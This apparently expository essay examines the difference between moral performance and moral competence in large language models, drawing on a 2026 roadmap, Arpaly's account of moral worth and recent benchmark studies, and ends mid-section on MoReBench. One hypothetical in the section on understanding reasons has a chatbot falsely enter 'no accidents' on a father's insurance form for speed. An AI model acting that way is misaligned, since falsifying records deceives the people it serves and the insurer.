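# Moral competence in large language models and the justification of moral attribution

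## Moral performance, moral competence and the case for telling them apart

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People ask these programs moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or how much to tell a dying parent. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, about recent studies in which many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, and even to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Researchers disagree about what such answers reveal about the systems that produce them, and much of the disagreement depends on a distinction between *moral performance* and *moral competence*.

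Suppose a man asks two models whether he may lie to his wife about his plans for Saturday, because he is arranging a surprise party for her. Both models reply, possibly in identical words, that he may, since she will learn the truth within hours and will be glad of it. The first model gives this reply because the lie protects something she would welcome, which is what makes the lie acceptable. The second gives it because the word "surprise" usually appears with approval in the text it learned from.

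Both models show moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs by whatever means. Only the first shows moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The difference becomes visible only when the case changes. If the man writes that he has moved the couple's savings into his own account and wants the news to come as a surprise, the first model will reverse its answer, but the second might not. If he describes the party without the word "surprise", mentioning only that thirty friends will be hiding in the kitchen, the second model may object because people generally disapprove of lying to a spouse. Moving the party from Saturday to Sunday, however, should not change the reply.

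No current model is as crude as the second model. A cue that a real model relies on could be a pattern across the whole message, and it could coincide with the right answer in nearly every message users send.

The definitions come from "A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models", published in *Nature* in February 2026. Julia Haas wrote it with ten colleagues, including May, from the AI company Google DeepMind and several universities, so the call for harder tests comes partly from a company whose own models would have to pass them. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) trace the terms "competence" and "performance" to the linguist Noam Chomsky. For Chomsky, competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance is the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who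 garbles a sentence still knows the grammar, so performance can fall short of competence. With language models, the worry is that performance may exceed competence. When a person speaks grammatically, we naturally infer that they know the grammar. Freire and colleagues argue that it is unsafe to infer moral competence in the same way when a model answers a moral question well.

Not everyone uses "moral competence" in this sense. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Taken literally, that definition would include the second model as long as its cue kept leading to the right answers. But the same researchers criticize earlier tests for looking at verdicts and neglecting reasoning, so the disagreement is smaller than the wording suggests. Freire and colleagues note that current models do not qualify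 under a stricter definition, which reserves the term for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. The roadmap's definition falls between these two. It requires that the right considerations produce the answer, but leaves open whether the system cares about anything.

### What training rewards

Developers build a language model in stages. The first, *pretraining*, uses an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good replies, and after that on feedback from people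 who compare or rate its answers, which makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. As Zhu and Lazar (2026) point out in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, these stages turned out to be enough for "at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning". Researchers had long expected that a machine would need a moral theory written into its code, or some counterpart of human moral learning, to reason morally.

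In this basic form, neither prediction nor feedback checks what an answer is based on. A rater who likes the reply about the party gives both models the same mark. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that predicting the next token does not require a model to weigh the values at stake in a moral question. To illustrate what could result, they describe a model that chooses among military targets. Striking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would wreck an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. The model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, and gives a respectable justification each time. Each answer looks fine alone, but no single scale of wrongness is consistent with all three, so the model cannot have reached them by picking out the greater wrong.

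Training on human feedback may widen the gap between moral performance and moral competence. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) proposes a "moral ventriloquism" hypothesis, that this training gives a model the rhetorical conventions of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind them. People who rate answers reward the rhetoric because they can see it.

None of this shows that trained models lack competence. Training can build abilities that it doesn't directly reward, and a model might predict text about moral life best by picking up the considerations that shape the text. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's moves changed, which is good evidence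 that the model was using it. The study doesn't establish whether anything similar holds for harm or fairness, and Freire and colleagues warn that finding information inside a model does not by itself show that the information drives the output. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, is more confident. He holds that models clearly pick up some deep moral understanding from predicting text, though he finds it puzzling that they learn good moral reasoning from data that contains so much bad moral reasoning.

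The training text also contains the standard moral dilemmas and much commentary on them. A model may therefore answer a well-known case correctly by reproducing someone else's reasoning. This is one source of what the roadmap calls the *facsimile problem*, the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from a convincing imitation of it.

### Three reasons to want evidence of competence

Haas and colleagues give three reasons why it matters where the second model's answers come from, even if the answers are good. We need evidence of competence to predict what a model will do, to establish appropriate public trust in it, and to justify moral attributions to it.

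The distinction matters for prediction because any test covers a limited number of cases, while a model in use meets cases that nobody tested. The second model has an excellent record until it meets a case where the word "surprise" doesn't match the facts, and nobody could predict that failure from the record. Evidence that a model responds to the relevant considerations would also be evidence about untested cases, because those considerations carry over to new cases and the cues may not. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, make the related point that if a system's verdicts can flip when only the wording changes, the good behaviour observed so far may not be a representative sample of its behaviour. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier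 research. The similarity between the models' ratings and people's ratings fell significantly, though by different amounts in different models, so part of the earlier agreement seems to have depended on the original phrasing.

UAB Reporter quotes the roadmap's fairly careful claim that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". That leaves room for other evidence. A developer who could sample widely enough from the cases a model will actually meet might predict its behaviour without knowing what produces it. This first argument is weaker if such sampling is feasible.

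The roadmap claims that evidence of competence supports "appropriate public trust" by showing "how and why a model responds to a moral scenario". It is concerned with trust that the system deserves. People who prefer a chatbot to The Ethicist already trust it, or at least like its advice, without any evidence of competence. One of its examples is a model that decides how to allocate organ transplants. If the model passed over a patient, her family could reasonably want to know what counted against her, and they could not learn that from a figure for the model's overall accuracy. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, similarly say that systems with roles in medical advice or the allocation of resources must be justifiable to the people they affect. They treat moral competence as necessary to ground the trust that legitimate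 deployment requires.

The third reason concerns what people are entitled to say about a model. May objects to researchers who credit models with "moral expertise" for giving plausible advice, because the phrase "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for". This objection would apply even if the second model never met a misleading message. Its answers would then be easy to predict, and users who relied on them would come to no harm. It would still be false to call the model a moral expert, because the moral features of a case played no part in its answers. A sceptic could accept this argument and reject the one about prediction, or the reverse.

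May said in April 2026 that he does not believe current systems have moral competence, but that "future AI systems might". This is his reading of the evidence, and he says the tests that could settle the question do not yet exist. His reason for building them is that future systems might be morally competent.

Zhu and Lazar think the pessimism has gone too far. They read the roadmap as saying that current evaluations often show moral performance at most. They grant that there are deep questions about how performance relates to competence, but they dispute the empirical case for pessimism. When they asked frontier models to write out the criteria for a good moral analysis of a dilemma, as philosophers had done, the models' lists captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations on the philosophers' lists. This is strong evidence that models can identify what is morally relevant in a written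 case, but weaker evidence that those considerations produce a model's verdict when a user simply asks what to do, which is the step at issue in the party example. Lazar says that his group has worked mostly on whether models recognise and understand reasons, and much less on whether they act on them.

### What a moral attribution can assert

A *moral attribution* ascribes a moral property to a system. People make these attributions casually, often several at once, and the properties differ considerably. Suppose a hospital uses the transplant model discussed earlier.

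A surgeon who says the model put one patient first because she would die soonest without a liver is attributing competence to it. The surgeon is claiming that the model responded to urgency, which is a relevant consideration. We can test this claim by varying the urgency, the patient's surname and the layout of the form, and checking whether the ranking changes only with urgency.

If someone says that the model refused to favour a hospital donor because that would have been unfair, they go further and attribute *moral agency* to it, the capacity to act for moral reasons and so to be subject to moral requirements. A correct ranking is not enough to support that claim. It would take evidence about what moves the system to act, and philosophers disagree about what else agency requires.

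If a patient dies after the model ranked him too low, his family may say the model is to blame. This attributes *moral responsibility* to the model, meaning that it is a fitting target of praise, blame or demands to answer for what it did. Judging that claim requires evidence about more than the model, because the hospital chose to use it and a company built it.

If the hospital's director tells the press that the model is trustworthy, she may mean only that it can be counted on to behave as expected. This is a claim about *reliance*, and a long record in similar cases may support it. Trusting the model in a fuller sense means attributing good will or commitment to it, and error rates do not measure either.

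Finally, an engineer may feel that it would be wrong to delete the model when a newer one arrives. The engineer is then attributing *moral status* to the model, which means that it matters morally for its own sake and can be harmed or wronged. The quality of the model's rankings is not good evidence of this. Freire and colleagues stress that attributing competence or agency to a system does not automatically imply that it has experiences or welfare. Moral status may also exist without moral competence. Shrimp lack that competence, but Lazar observes that they might have interests that count morally. However, Lazar distinguishes having such interests from *personhood*, the standing to make valid claims against others, and thinks that almost any plausible account of personhood will require a kind of competence in handling reasons. Evidence of competence could therefore bear on one sort of moral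 status but not on another.

People's behaviour gives some reason to distinguish attributing reasoning to a chatbot from attributing feelings to it. Freire and colleagues report a study in which Colombatto, Birch and Fleming compared what participants believed about ChatGPT with how readily they took its advice. Participants who credited it with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice, while those who credited it with emotions and feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to. The study does not show that either belief caused the behaviour, but it suggests that a person can come to see a chatbot as more human-like without becoming more willing to follow its advice.

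## What moral competence requires

A morally relevant consideration is a fact about a case that counts for or against doing something, such as the fact that a wife will be glad of a surprise party. A system produces an answer "on the basis of" that fact only if the fact helps produce the answer. Mentioning the fact is not enough, because the model that relied on the word "surprise" could still add a sentence about the wife's pleasure.

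To be the basis of an answer, a morally relevant consideration must also influence the answer in the direction it actually supports. Suppose a quirk of training makes a model more likely to advise postponing an operation whenever a patient reports severe pain. The model gives this advice on a day when the surgeon has flu and postponing is right. The patient's pain was morally relevant and influenced the advice, but it was a reason to operate sooner, so it was not the basis of the correct answer.

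A person can act on the basis of moral considerations without slow or conscious deliberation. Someone who pulls a child out of the road, for example, acts on the basis of the danger without rehearsing an argument. Capacities of this kind are hard to observe directly, so researchers have looked for parts of them that a system can display in writing.

### Five abilities in one case

Kilov and colleagues divide moral reasoning into five abilities and test models and people on each.

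A woman writes to a chatbot on a Thursday evening. Her father, who is 79, clipped a parked silver Volvo on his way to rehearse Fauré's Requiem with his choir and drove off without leaving a note. He told her in confidence and asked her not to tell her mother, who doesn't drive and has hospital appointments twice a week. She asks whether she should keep quiet.

The daughter needs an adviser who can *identify the morally relevant features* of her situation. These include that a stranger's car is damaged and the stranger doesn't know who did it, that her father may no longer be safe on the road, that he spoke in confidence, and that his wife depends on him for lifts. The colour of the car, the day of the week and the Fauré are morally irrelevant.

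The adviser then has to *weight* these features. Kilov and colleagues had the models divide 100 points among the features they had listed. In the adviser's case, the possible danger to other people might get 45 points, the stranger's loss 25, and the confidence and the mother's appointments 15 each. Reasonable people would choose different numbers, but anyone who gave 60 points to the father's embarrassment would have misjudged the case.

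*Assigning reasons* means explaining why each feature matters. The dent matters because the owner will otherwise pay for a repair that the father owes. The father's decision to confide in his daughter matters because he could have hidden the accident, and he may hide the next one if she betrays him. An adviser who says that the dent matters because the police might trace it has identified the right feature but given the wrong reason.

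Next, the adviser must *reach a coherent judgment* that the reasons support. Perhaps the daughter can keep the secret from her mother for now, provided that her father contacts the owner and has his eyes tested before he drives again. If he refuses, the danger to others outweighs keeping his secret. A reply fails this requirement if it gives 45 points to danger but concludes that she should do nothing because families stick together, even if everything before that conclusion was sensible.

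The fifth ability is *noticing missing information*. The daughter hasn't said whether her father saw the Volvo, or whether this has happened before. A first scrape in a narrow street calls for an apology and a cheque, while a third in two months may mean he should stop driving. A good adviser asks, or explains how the advice depends on the answer.

An early mistake affects everything after it, since nobody can weigh a feature they have overlooked. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that this made the abilities difficult to isolate in their experiments.

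They also argue that most test cases identify the morally relevant features for the respondent, which they call *pre-highlighting*. Whoever writes the case keeps only the details with obvious moral importance, describes them with loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and ends with a forced choice. The daughter's message would become "An elderly man hits a parked car and flees. His daughter has promised to keep it secret. Should she report him?" This version leaves out the hospital appointments, and "flees" already implies that he did wrong. Several of the models that Kilov and colleagues tested did well on pre-highlighted cases but were worse than people at finding the relevant features among irrelevant details.

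Tests have covered the five abilities very unevenly. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one examined verdicts, and about half asked for justifications. Only three examined whether a model can tell that it needs more information.

### Understanding reasons and acting on them

A system could have all five abilities and still behave badly. Suppose the daughter's chatbot also handles her parents' paperwork. It explains well why the father owes it to the Volvo's owner to get in touch, then fills in his insurance renewal and enters "no accidents" because the form goes through faster that way.

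Lazar defines *normative competence* as the ability to "recognize, understand, and act on reasons", and moral competence is the part of it that deals with moral reasons. He distinguishes *analytical competence*, which is recognising moral reasons and knowing which actions they support, from *practical competence*, which is being disposed to act as those reasons support. The chatbot has analytical competence but lacks practical competence. The reverse is also possible, since some people have good instincts but are bad at discussing them. Reasoning can even get in the way. Lazar borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's phrase "one thought too many" for such cases, as when a man consults his principles before rescuing his own drowning wife.

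Snoswell and colleagues make much the same distinction, which they take from the philosopher Julia Driver. They think current models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour, and they see this as an opportunity. Checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, so developers could use a model's moral judgment to train its behaviour. Lazar calls the focus on analytical competence a bet that might prove wrong. He observes that people who want to behave more ethically do not usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct route.

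Lazar's other distinction is between local and global competence. *Local competence* is reasoning well about a particular case, and it corresponds roughly to the first four of the five abilities. *Global competence* is reasoning about many cases in a way that makes sense as a whole. He divides global competence into consistency, robustness and coherence, and the Volvo can illustrate each.

A model is *consistent* if it gives the same advice when the daughter sends the same message twice. It is *robust* if the advice stays the same when the silver Volvo becomes a red Fiat, or the choir becomes a bowls club. It is *coherent* if the advice changes appropriately when morally relevant details change. If the father had clipped a cyclist, for example, the advice should become more urgent. If a model told the daughter to speak up about the Volvo but keep quiet about the cyclist, the two pieces of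 advice would not make sense together, even if it gave a respectable argument for each.

Consistency is hard to judge in language models because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can produce different replies. Lazar wonders what to conclude about a model whose individual replies vary but whose majority answer over many attempts is stable. One could call the model incompetent or treat the majority answer as its true one. The daughter will probably ask only once, so a stable majority answer won't help her much unless the developer builds repeated sampling into the product. Libert and colleagues include a related condition, *decisiveness*, in their account of moral competence. A model fails this condition if it intervenes in half of all identical runs, but passes if it always waits for a human.

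Coherence allows for changing one's mind. Lazar follows the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people should adjust their principles and their particular judgments to each other until they fit, so an apparent contradiction is a reason to revise one or the other. Lazar considers coherence the most important of the three because current models can easily produce an ad hoc justification for any side of a question. If a model's justifications have to fit together across many cases, there is more reason to think that they reflect what determines its judgments.

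One part of coherence, which Libert and colleagues call *monotonicity*, is fairly easy to check. When a single morally relevant quantity increases and everything else stays the same, a verdict may change at some threshold but not change back. Suppose a model tells the daughter to speak up about a £200 dent, keep quiet about a £500 dent and speak up about a £1,000 dent. The size of the stranger's loss alone can't explain those answers.

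### Why competence is hard to establish

Haas and colleagues name three obstacles to showing that a model has moral competence. One of them, the facsimile problem, mostly affects tests of local competence. To address it, as UAB Reporter explains, they propose questions that models have not seen before, written to stop models from relying on their ability to predict the answer people want.

The second obstacle is *moral multidimensionality*. Many considerations bear on a moral question, and which of them matter depends on the context. The day of the surprise party would usually be irrelevant, but if the wife keeps the Sabbath, it matters whether the party is on Saturday or Sunday. Neither a model nor a tester can therefore rely on a fixed list of relevant features. The roadmap proposes varying many features within each question, some relevant and some not, to find out which of them change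 the answer. The tester still has to decide which features are relevant to each question.

That decision raises the third obstacle, *pluralism*. Reasonable people differ about morality, and so do cultures. In some families a father's confidence would count for far more than 15 points. The roadmap holds that a clever test cannot remove this difficulty, and it suggests a "global initiative" to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

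Freire and colleagues instead take the pluralism problem to be that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one of its own. Both problems may be real, but they need different remedies. Cultural disagreement makes it unclear which answers testers should accept, but even if testers agreed on that, they still wouldn't know whether a model that shifts between perspectives has a single moral outlook to test.

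Lazar's group responds to cultural disagreement by asking whether a verdict is *reasonable* rather than right. A reasonable verdict is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range, so this standard does not penalize a model for siding with one respectable tradition against another. Lazar accepts that the range includes some unattractive outlooks, such as that of a libertarian who bases all of morality on selfish non-interference. A model could be morally competent in this sense and still give advice that many people would find cold.

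### The sperm-donor case

One of the roadmap's examples is meant to get around the facsimile problem. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* summarises it as a father donating sperm to help his son conceive a child. UAB Reporter describes it, slightly imprecisely, as a father becoming his own half-brother.

In this example, Daniel and his wife Ruth cannot conceive with Daniel's sperm, so a clinic uses sperm from Daniel's father, George. Ruth gives birth to a boy, and Daniel raises him as his son. George is the boy's genetic father but has the role of grandfather in the family. Because George is also Daniel's father, Daniel and the boy are genetically half-brothers.

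The donation superficially sounds like incest, and text that mentions a father's sperm and his son's wife together probably tends to be disapproving. The usual objections to incest are that it involves sex between close relatives, that an older relative can exploit a younger one, and that the children of close relatives have a higher risk of inherited disease. The donation involves no sex, Daniel and Ruth are adults who want the child, and the genetic parents, George and Ruth, are not blood relatives.

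Other considerations do bear on the case. Ruth may have felt unable to refuse. The couple will have to decide what to tell the boy, and George may start to expect a father's say in how they bring him up. A model that tracks moral reasons will raise concerns like these, and may well approve of the plan if they are resolved. A model that reacts to the resemblance will warn the couple about incest, or about the dangers of inbreeding, which this child does not face.

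The test is sharper if George instead donates sperm to help his daughter conceive with her own egg. The message is almost the same, but the genetic parents are now father and daughter, and the child's risk of inherited disease is high. A model that tracks the reasons should now respond with a strong objection, while one that has only learned to treat donation within families as acceptable will approve both plans. Replacing George with Daniel's brother in the original case should change the answer much less, since that mainly removes the difference in generation.

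A morally competent model could still object to the original plan. Catholic teaching, for example, rejects donor sperm from anyone. A model that reasons from that position should object just as firmly to an anonymous donor, so a follow-up question about one can distinguish principled disapproval from a reaction to the word "father". New variants are now more informative than the original case, which has been in print since February 2026 and which newer models may have learned along with its explanation.

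### Moral worth

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) distinguishes an action's moral desirability, which depends on whether it is right and how good or bad it is, from its *moral worth*, the extent to which the agent deserves praise or blame for it. If two people give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other on an accountant's advice, their actions are equally desirable, but the compassionate donor deserves more praise. On Arpaly's account, people deserve praise for a right action when they do it for the reasons that make it right.

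Arpaly starts from Immanuel Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. She denies that the grocer lacks credit because his motive is unreliable and could lead him to cheat tomorrow. She imagines a world in which an invisible hand ensures that the pursuit of profit always produces right actions. The grocer in that world is perfectly reliable, yet it still seems accidental that he acts well. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a superb novel. If the same holds for language models, a record of good answers, however long, could be evidence of moral competence but could not constitute it.

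Wanting to do right is not enough either. Arpaly describes Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is generally permissible but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. Ron very much wants to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he sincerely wants to do the right thing. Refraining is right, but he deserves no praise for it, because Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes killing her wrong.

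Ron is also a problem for attempts to establish moral competence from the pattern of a system's answers alone. His judgments could be stable, decisive and coherent. Changing Tamara's ethnicity would reveal his error, but only to a tester who already knew that ethnicity is irrelevant to whether one may kill someone. Libert and colleagues say that their conditions require no moral standard, apart from a rule against choosing an option when everyone affected prefers another that the relevant authorities permit. This is plausible for changes of punctuation or wording, which nobody considers morally relevant. For more substantial changes, deciding which are relevant is itself a moral judgment. Libert and colleagues offer their conditions as minimum requirements for any acceptable system, and a system could meet them while judging as Ron does.

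The definition of moral competence borrows Arpaly's central requirement that whatever makes an action right should also produce it, but not the praise she attaches to meeting that requirement. Moral worth belongs to a single action, whereas competence is a lasting capacity, and a person can have one without the other. A grocer who understands fairness and usually acts on it is still competent if he sets one afternoon's prices with only profit in mind. A callous man who helps a stranger just once, because she is in distress, performs an action with moral worth but lacks moral competence.

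Arpaly also writes about agents who act *for* reasons, while the definition refers only to producing outputs. Lazar lists whether language models act for the right reasons as an open question. One can accept that a consideration produced a model's answer without accepting that the model had a motive.

### Judging well, explaining well and predicting

People who judge well but cannot explain themselves are a good test of the definition. Arpaly's example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery in Mark Twain's novel. Huckleberry believes, as his society has taught him, that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and concludes that he is a bad boy. Arpaly finds Huckleberry praiseworthy on a reading in which his time with Jim on the raft has led him to see Jim as a person like himself. On that reading, this perception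 stops him from turning Jim in, although he never puts it into words.

Huckleberry would do terribly on the exercise that Kilov and colleagues set. He would list Miss Watson's property rights as the most important feature and conclude that he should hand Jim over. Yet he protects Jim because he responds to Jim's personhood, so in this matter he satisfies the definition. Being able to explain a judgment is therefore good evidence of competence but not part of it. A test that relies on written explanations could miss a system that responds to the right things but describes them badly.

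Arpaly also considers a less flattering reading, on which Huckleberry is moved by something like the mechanism that makes people favour animals with big eyes. In that case he isn't acting for reasons, and his good deed is an accident. He does the same thing on both readings, so to choose between them we would have to know what he would have done in other circumstances, for instance with a runaway who was just as much a person but far less endearing. The same difficulty arises with a language model that protects someone in a story.

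An adviser might explain well but judge badly. He identifies everything that matters about the Volvo, gives excellent reasons, and still tells the daughter to say nothing and let her father carry on driving. He lacks moral competence as an adviser, because the definition requires appropriate outputs and his advice is not appropriate. The case is less clear for a language model, since an explanation is itself an output. A model might produce a sound analysis based on the right considerations, and then a bad verdict or a bad action. It seems best to call such a model competent at moral analysis and incompetent at deciding what to do. Claims about moral competence should therefore specify what kind of output they concern.

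The third test is a system that always predicts the verdict most people would give. Kilov and colleagues compare it to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. That system would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and its predictions would not make it competent at mathematics. Similarly, in Huckleberry's home town, the moral predictor would advise turning Jim in, because most people there would say the same.

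It is harder to say what the predictor lacks when popular opinion is right. To predict verdicts about unfamiliar cases, it would probably have to register injuries, promises and whatever else people respond to. Morally relevant considerations would then help to produce its answers, but only as clues to what people will say, along with everything else that sways opinion. If an ugly description makes people condemn an action more harshly, the predictor will too. The definition excludes the predictor only if we read "on the basis of" strictly, so that an injury has to count against the action itself. If any influence is enough, the predictor would qualify whenever the public was right.

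### Whether competence requires concern

Some philosophers would say that all this leaves out the most important part of moral competence. Freire and colleagues point out that accounts of human moral judgment usually include feeling, bodily experience, social learning and taking part in practices with norms, as well as inference. Moral decisions also affect the lives of the people who make them, and nothing comparable is true of a language model. These differences are the reason for the stricter definition of moral competence, which current models do not meet.

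*Sentimentalism*, the view that moral judgment depends on emotion, gives this objection a theoretical basis. A sentimentalist could argue that someone who notices another person's pain but feels nothing has not understood why the pain is a reason to help. A model could likewise list the danger to cyclists, give it 45 points and explain its importance without caring about it.

Concern also affects behaviour, as another of Arpaly's examples shows. After her first affair ends, Flaubert's Madame Bovary takes up charity. She sews clothes for the poor and sends wood to women in childbirth, but loses interest when her next lover comes along. Anyone who had watched her only during those weeks of charity would have thought well of her.

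However, an observer can check for part of what her charity lacked. We expect people who care about others to keep responding to their needs even when it is inconvenient, unrewarded or unobserved. Researchers can test whether a system does this without settling whether it feels anything or is conscious. This is the weaker, functional sense of moral competence, and it fits May's remark to UAB Reporter that an AI "should be sensitive to morally relevant reasons".

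In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) test one part of this functional sense, *moral sensitivity*, which they define as the ability to identify the morally relevant features of a situation and use them as the basis for action. They ask a model to list the relevant features of a short moral case. Then they add a distraction, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history, and ask again. A program converts both lists into numbers that represent their meaning and measures their similarity. If the meaning stays the same, the distraction has not changed which features the model picks out. The method needs no person or second model to grade the answers.

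Stability alone would prove little, because a model that answered "harm, honesty and fairness" to every question would be perfectly stable. The method therefore depends on earlier comparisons with human answers for evidence that models identify the right features in clean cases. It also covers only half of its starting definition, because listing a feature is different from acting on it. Huckleberry would act on the right features but fail to identify them, and the chatbot that entered "no accidents" would do the opposite.

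The functional sense lets researchers hold models to moral standards without blaming the models. Snoswell and colleagues write about what language models ought to do, but explain that they are making no claim about moral status or guilt. They mean that a model's failure could justify guilt or blame on the part of the user or developer.

A sentimentalist can accept such tests and still deny that they measure moral competence. Lazar thinks that language models could eventually provide evidence about sentimentalism itself. A system that judged well without feeling anything would look like a counterexample. But if its judgments depended on internal circuits that play the role of emotions, the theory might gain support. A sentimentalist could reply to the apparent counterexample that a system without feelings makes no moral judgments, however good its answers are. No test of those answers could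 refute this reply, but the reply gives no reason to expect the system's advice to the daughter to be worse.

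## What tests of language models have found

Most published tests of moral competence compare a model's verdicts with an answer key. Snoswell and colleagues found such comparisons in 52 of the 69 papers they surveyed, which date from 2020 to mid-2025. The key often comes from online workers who judged the same cases, and sometimes from experts. Only 28 papers examined whether a model answered similar or repeated questions consistently, and ten examined whether its verdicts were reasonable, regardless of whether they matched the key.

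An answer key based on majority votes can be incoherent. Suppose three people consider whether Tom must drive his neighbour to the airport. Ann thinks he must, because he promised to and the promise binds him. Bob agrees that Tom promised, but thinks the promise lapsed when the neighbour changed flights. Carla thinks such a promise would still bind him, but that he never made it. The majority view is then that Tom promised, that the promise would bind him, and that he doesn't have to drive. These conclusions are inconsistent, yet a model would have to endorse all three to get full marks. Partly for this reason, Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to give up on a single correct answer in all but extreme cases.

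The test cases have weaknesses too. Of the 69 papers, 66 used a fixed set of cases, which newer models may have been trained on. Almost all the papers also pre-highlighted the morally relevant features, which Snoswell and colleagues describe as doing "99% of the work on behalf of the model" and then grading it on the rest. They found only one possible exception, in which Hendrycks and colleagues had models play text adventure games and pick out what mattered as events unfolded.

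### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see how much pre-highlighting helps. The first used 12 cases from earlier research. Six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3) and 22 members of the public answered questions that tested the five abilities described earlier. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

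The researchers converted the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from head-to-head results. If A's score exceeds B's by *d*, A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). With the public's answers set at zero, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so it would win about 58 per cent of comparisons with them. o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored higher than the public on this task, and no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks. These leads are modest, but the researchers compared each model's first attempt with the best of four to six human answers to each case, which was a higher standard than an average person's answer.

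The second experiment used 12 new cases, which the researchers adapted from unpublished stories. They removed morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now scored −0.35 for identifying relevant features, so it would lose about 59 per cent of comparisons with the public. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also scored below the public, while the other three models did about as well. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than the public at noticing missing information.

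The irrelevant details may have confused the models, but the second experiment also changed several other things that could have contributed to the reversal. The cases were new, so no model could have memorised a discussion of them, and they contained no loaded words to point to the moral issues. Different people wrote the human answers, and different people judged them. If the models had relied on memorised cases or helpful vocabulary, that would be a reason to distrust their earlier high scores, but it would not show that they were bad at ignoring irrelevant details.

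The second experiment also included answers from professional philosophers, which did no better than the public's on any task. Philosophical training may not help much with everyday dilemmas, or the judges may have been unable to recognise its benefits. Lazar, who worked on the study, now says he was already sceptical of such ratings because length and style can sway them. The version Kilov and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 reported the same two experiments on the same number of models.

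In a separate and much larger study that month, Kilov and colleagues tested newer models on 1,000 cases: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. The cases covered harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, in settings that ranged from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. This is the study of moral sensitivity that compares the features a model lists as relevant before and after the researchers add a distraction.

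The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but changed the lists' meaning much less. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, each model averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. To check that the measure could detect failure, the researchers tried a tiny model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, whose scores fell to the level of unrelated cases under several distractions. Lazar says of the larger models that "they see right through the noise", though he acknowledges that the test may not be hard enough to tell good models apart.

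Beating the score for unrelated cases is a fairly weak test, because the average can stay high even when a model drops a feature. Suppose a model lists six features of a case, and after a distraction five of them have close matches that score 0.86. If the sixth disappears and its nearest match scores only 0.61, the average is still about 0.82. In the Volvo case, the missing feature could be that the father may no longer be safe to drive.

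The cases may also have been easier than those in the 2025 experiment. GPT-5.4 wrote them, and a program kept those with plenty of moral vocabulary, favoring the clearest examples of each moral concern. The distractions added irrelevant material but were not designed to remove that vocabulary, so a model could have found the relevant features by looking for words such as "betrayed" or "cruel", which the 2025 researchers had tried to take out. The result is good evidence that irrelevant material alone no longer stops leading models from listing the features of a clearly worded case, but much weaker evidence that they would notice those features in an account of someone's week written without moral vocabulary.

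The larger study did not include any people either. Lazar's summary that models beat humans, "including philosophers", at identifying relevant features goes beyond what either study found. Philosophers took part only in the second experiment of 2025, where no model did significantly better than the public at this task.

### MoReBench and its reanalysis

Chiu and colleagues released MoReBench in 2025 to grade moral reasoning without an answer key for verdicts. It has 1,000 dilemmas, each with a *rubric*, a list of criteria a good analysis should meet. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from Lazar's research group, experts wrote 23,018 criteria in all. A model analyses a dilemma in its own way, and a second model decides whether the analysis meets each criterion. More important criteria count for more.

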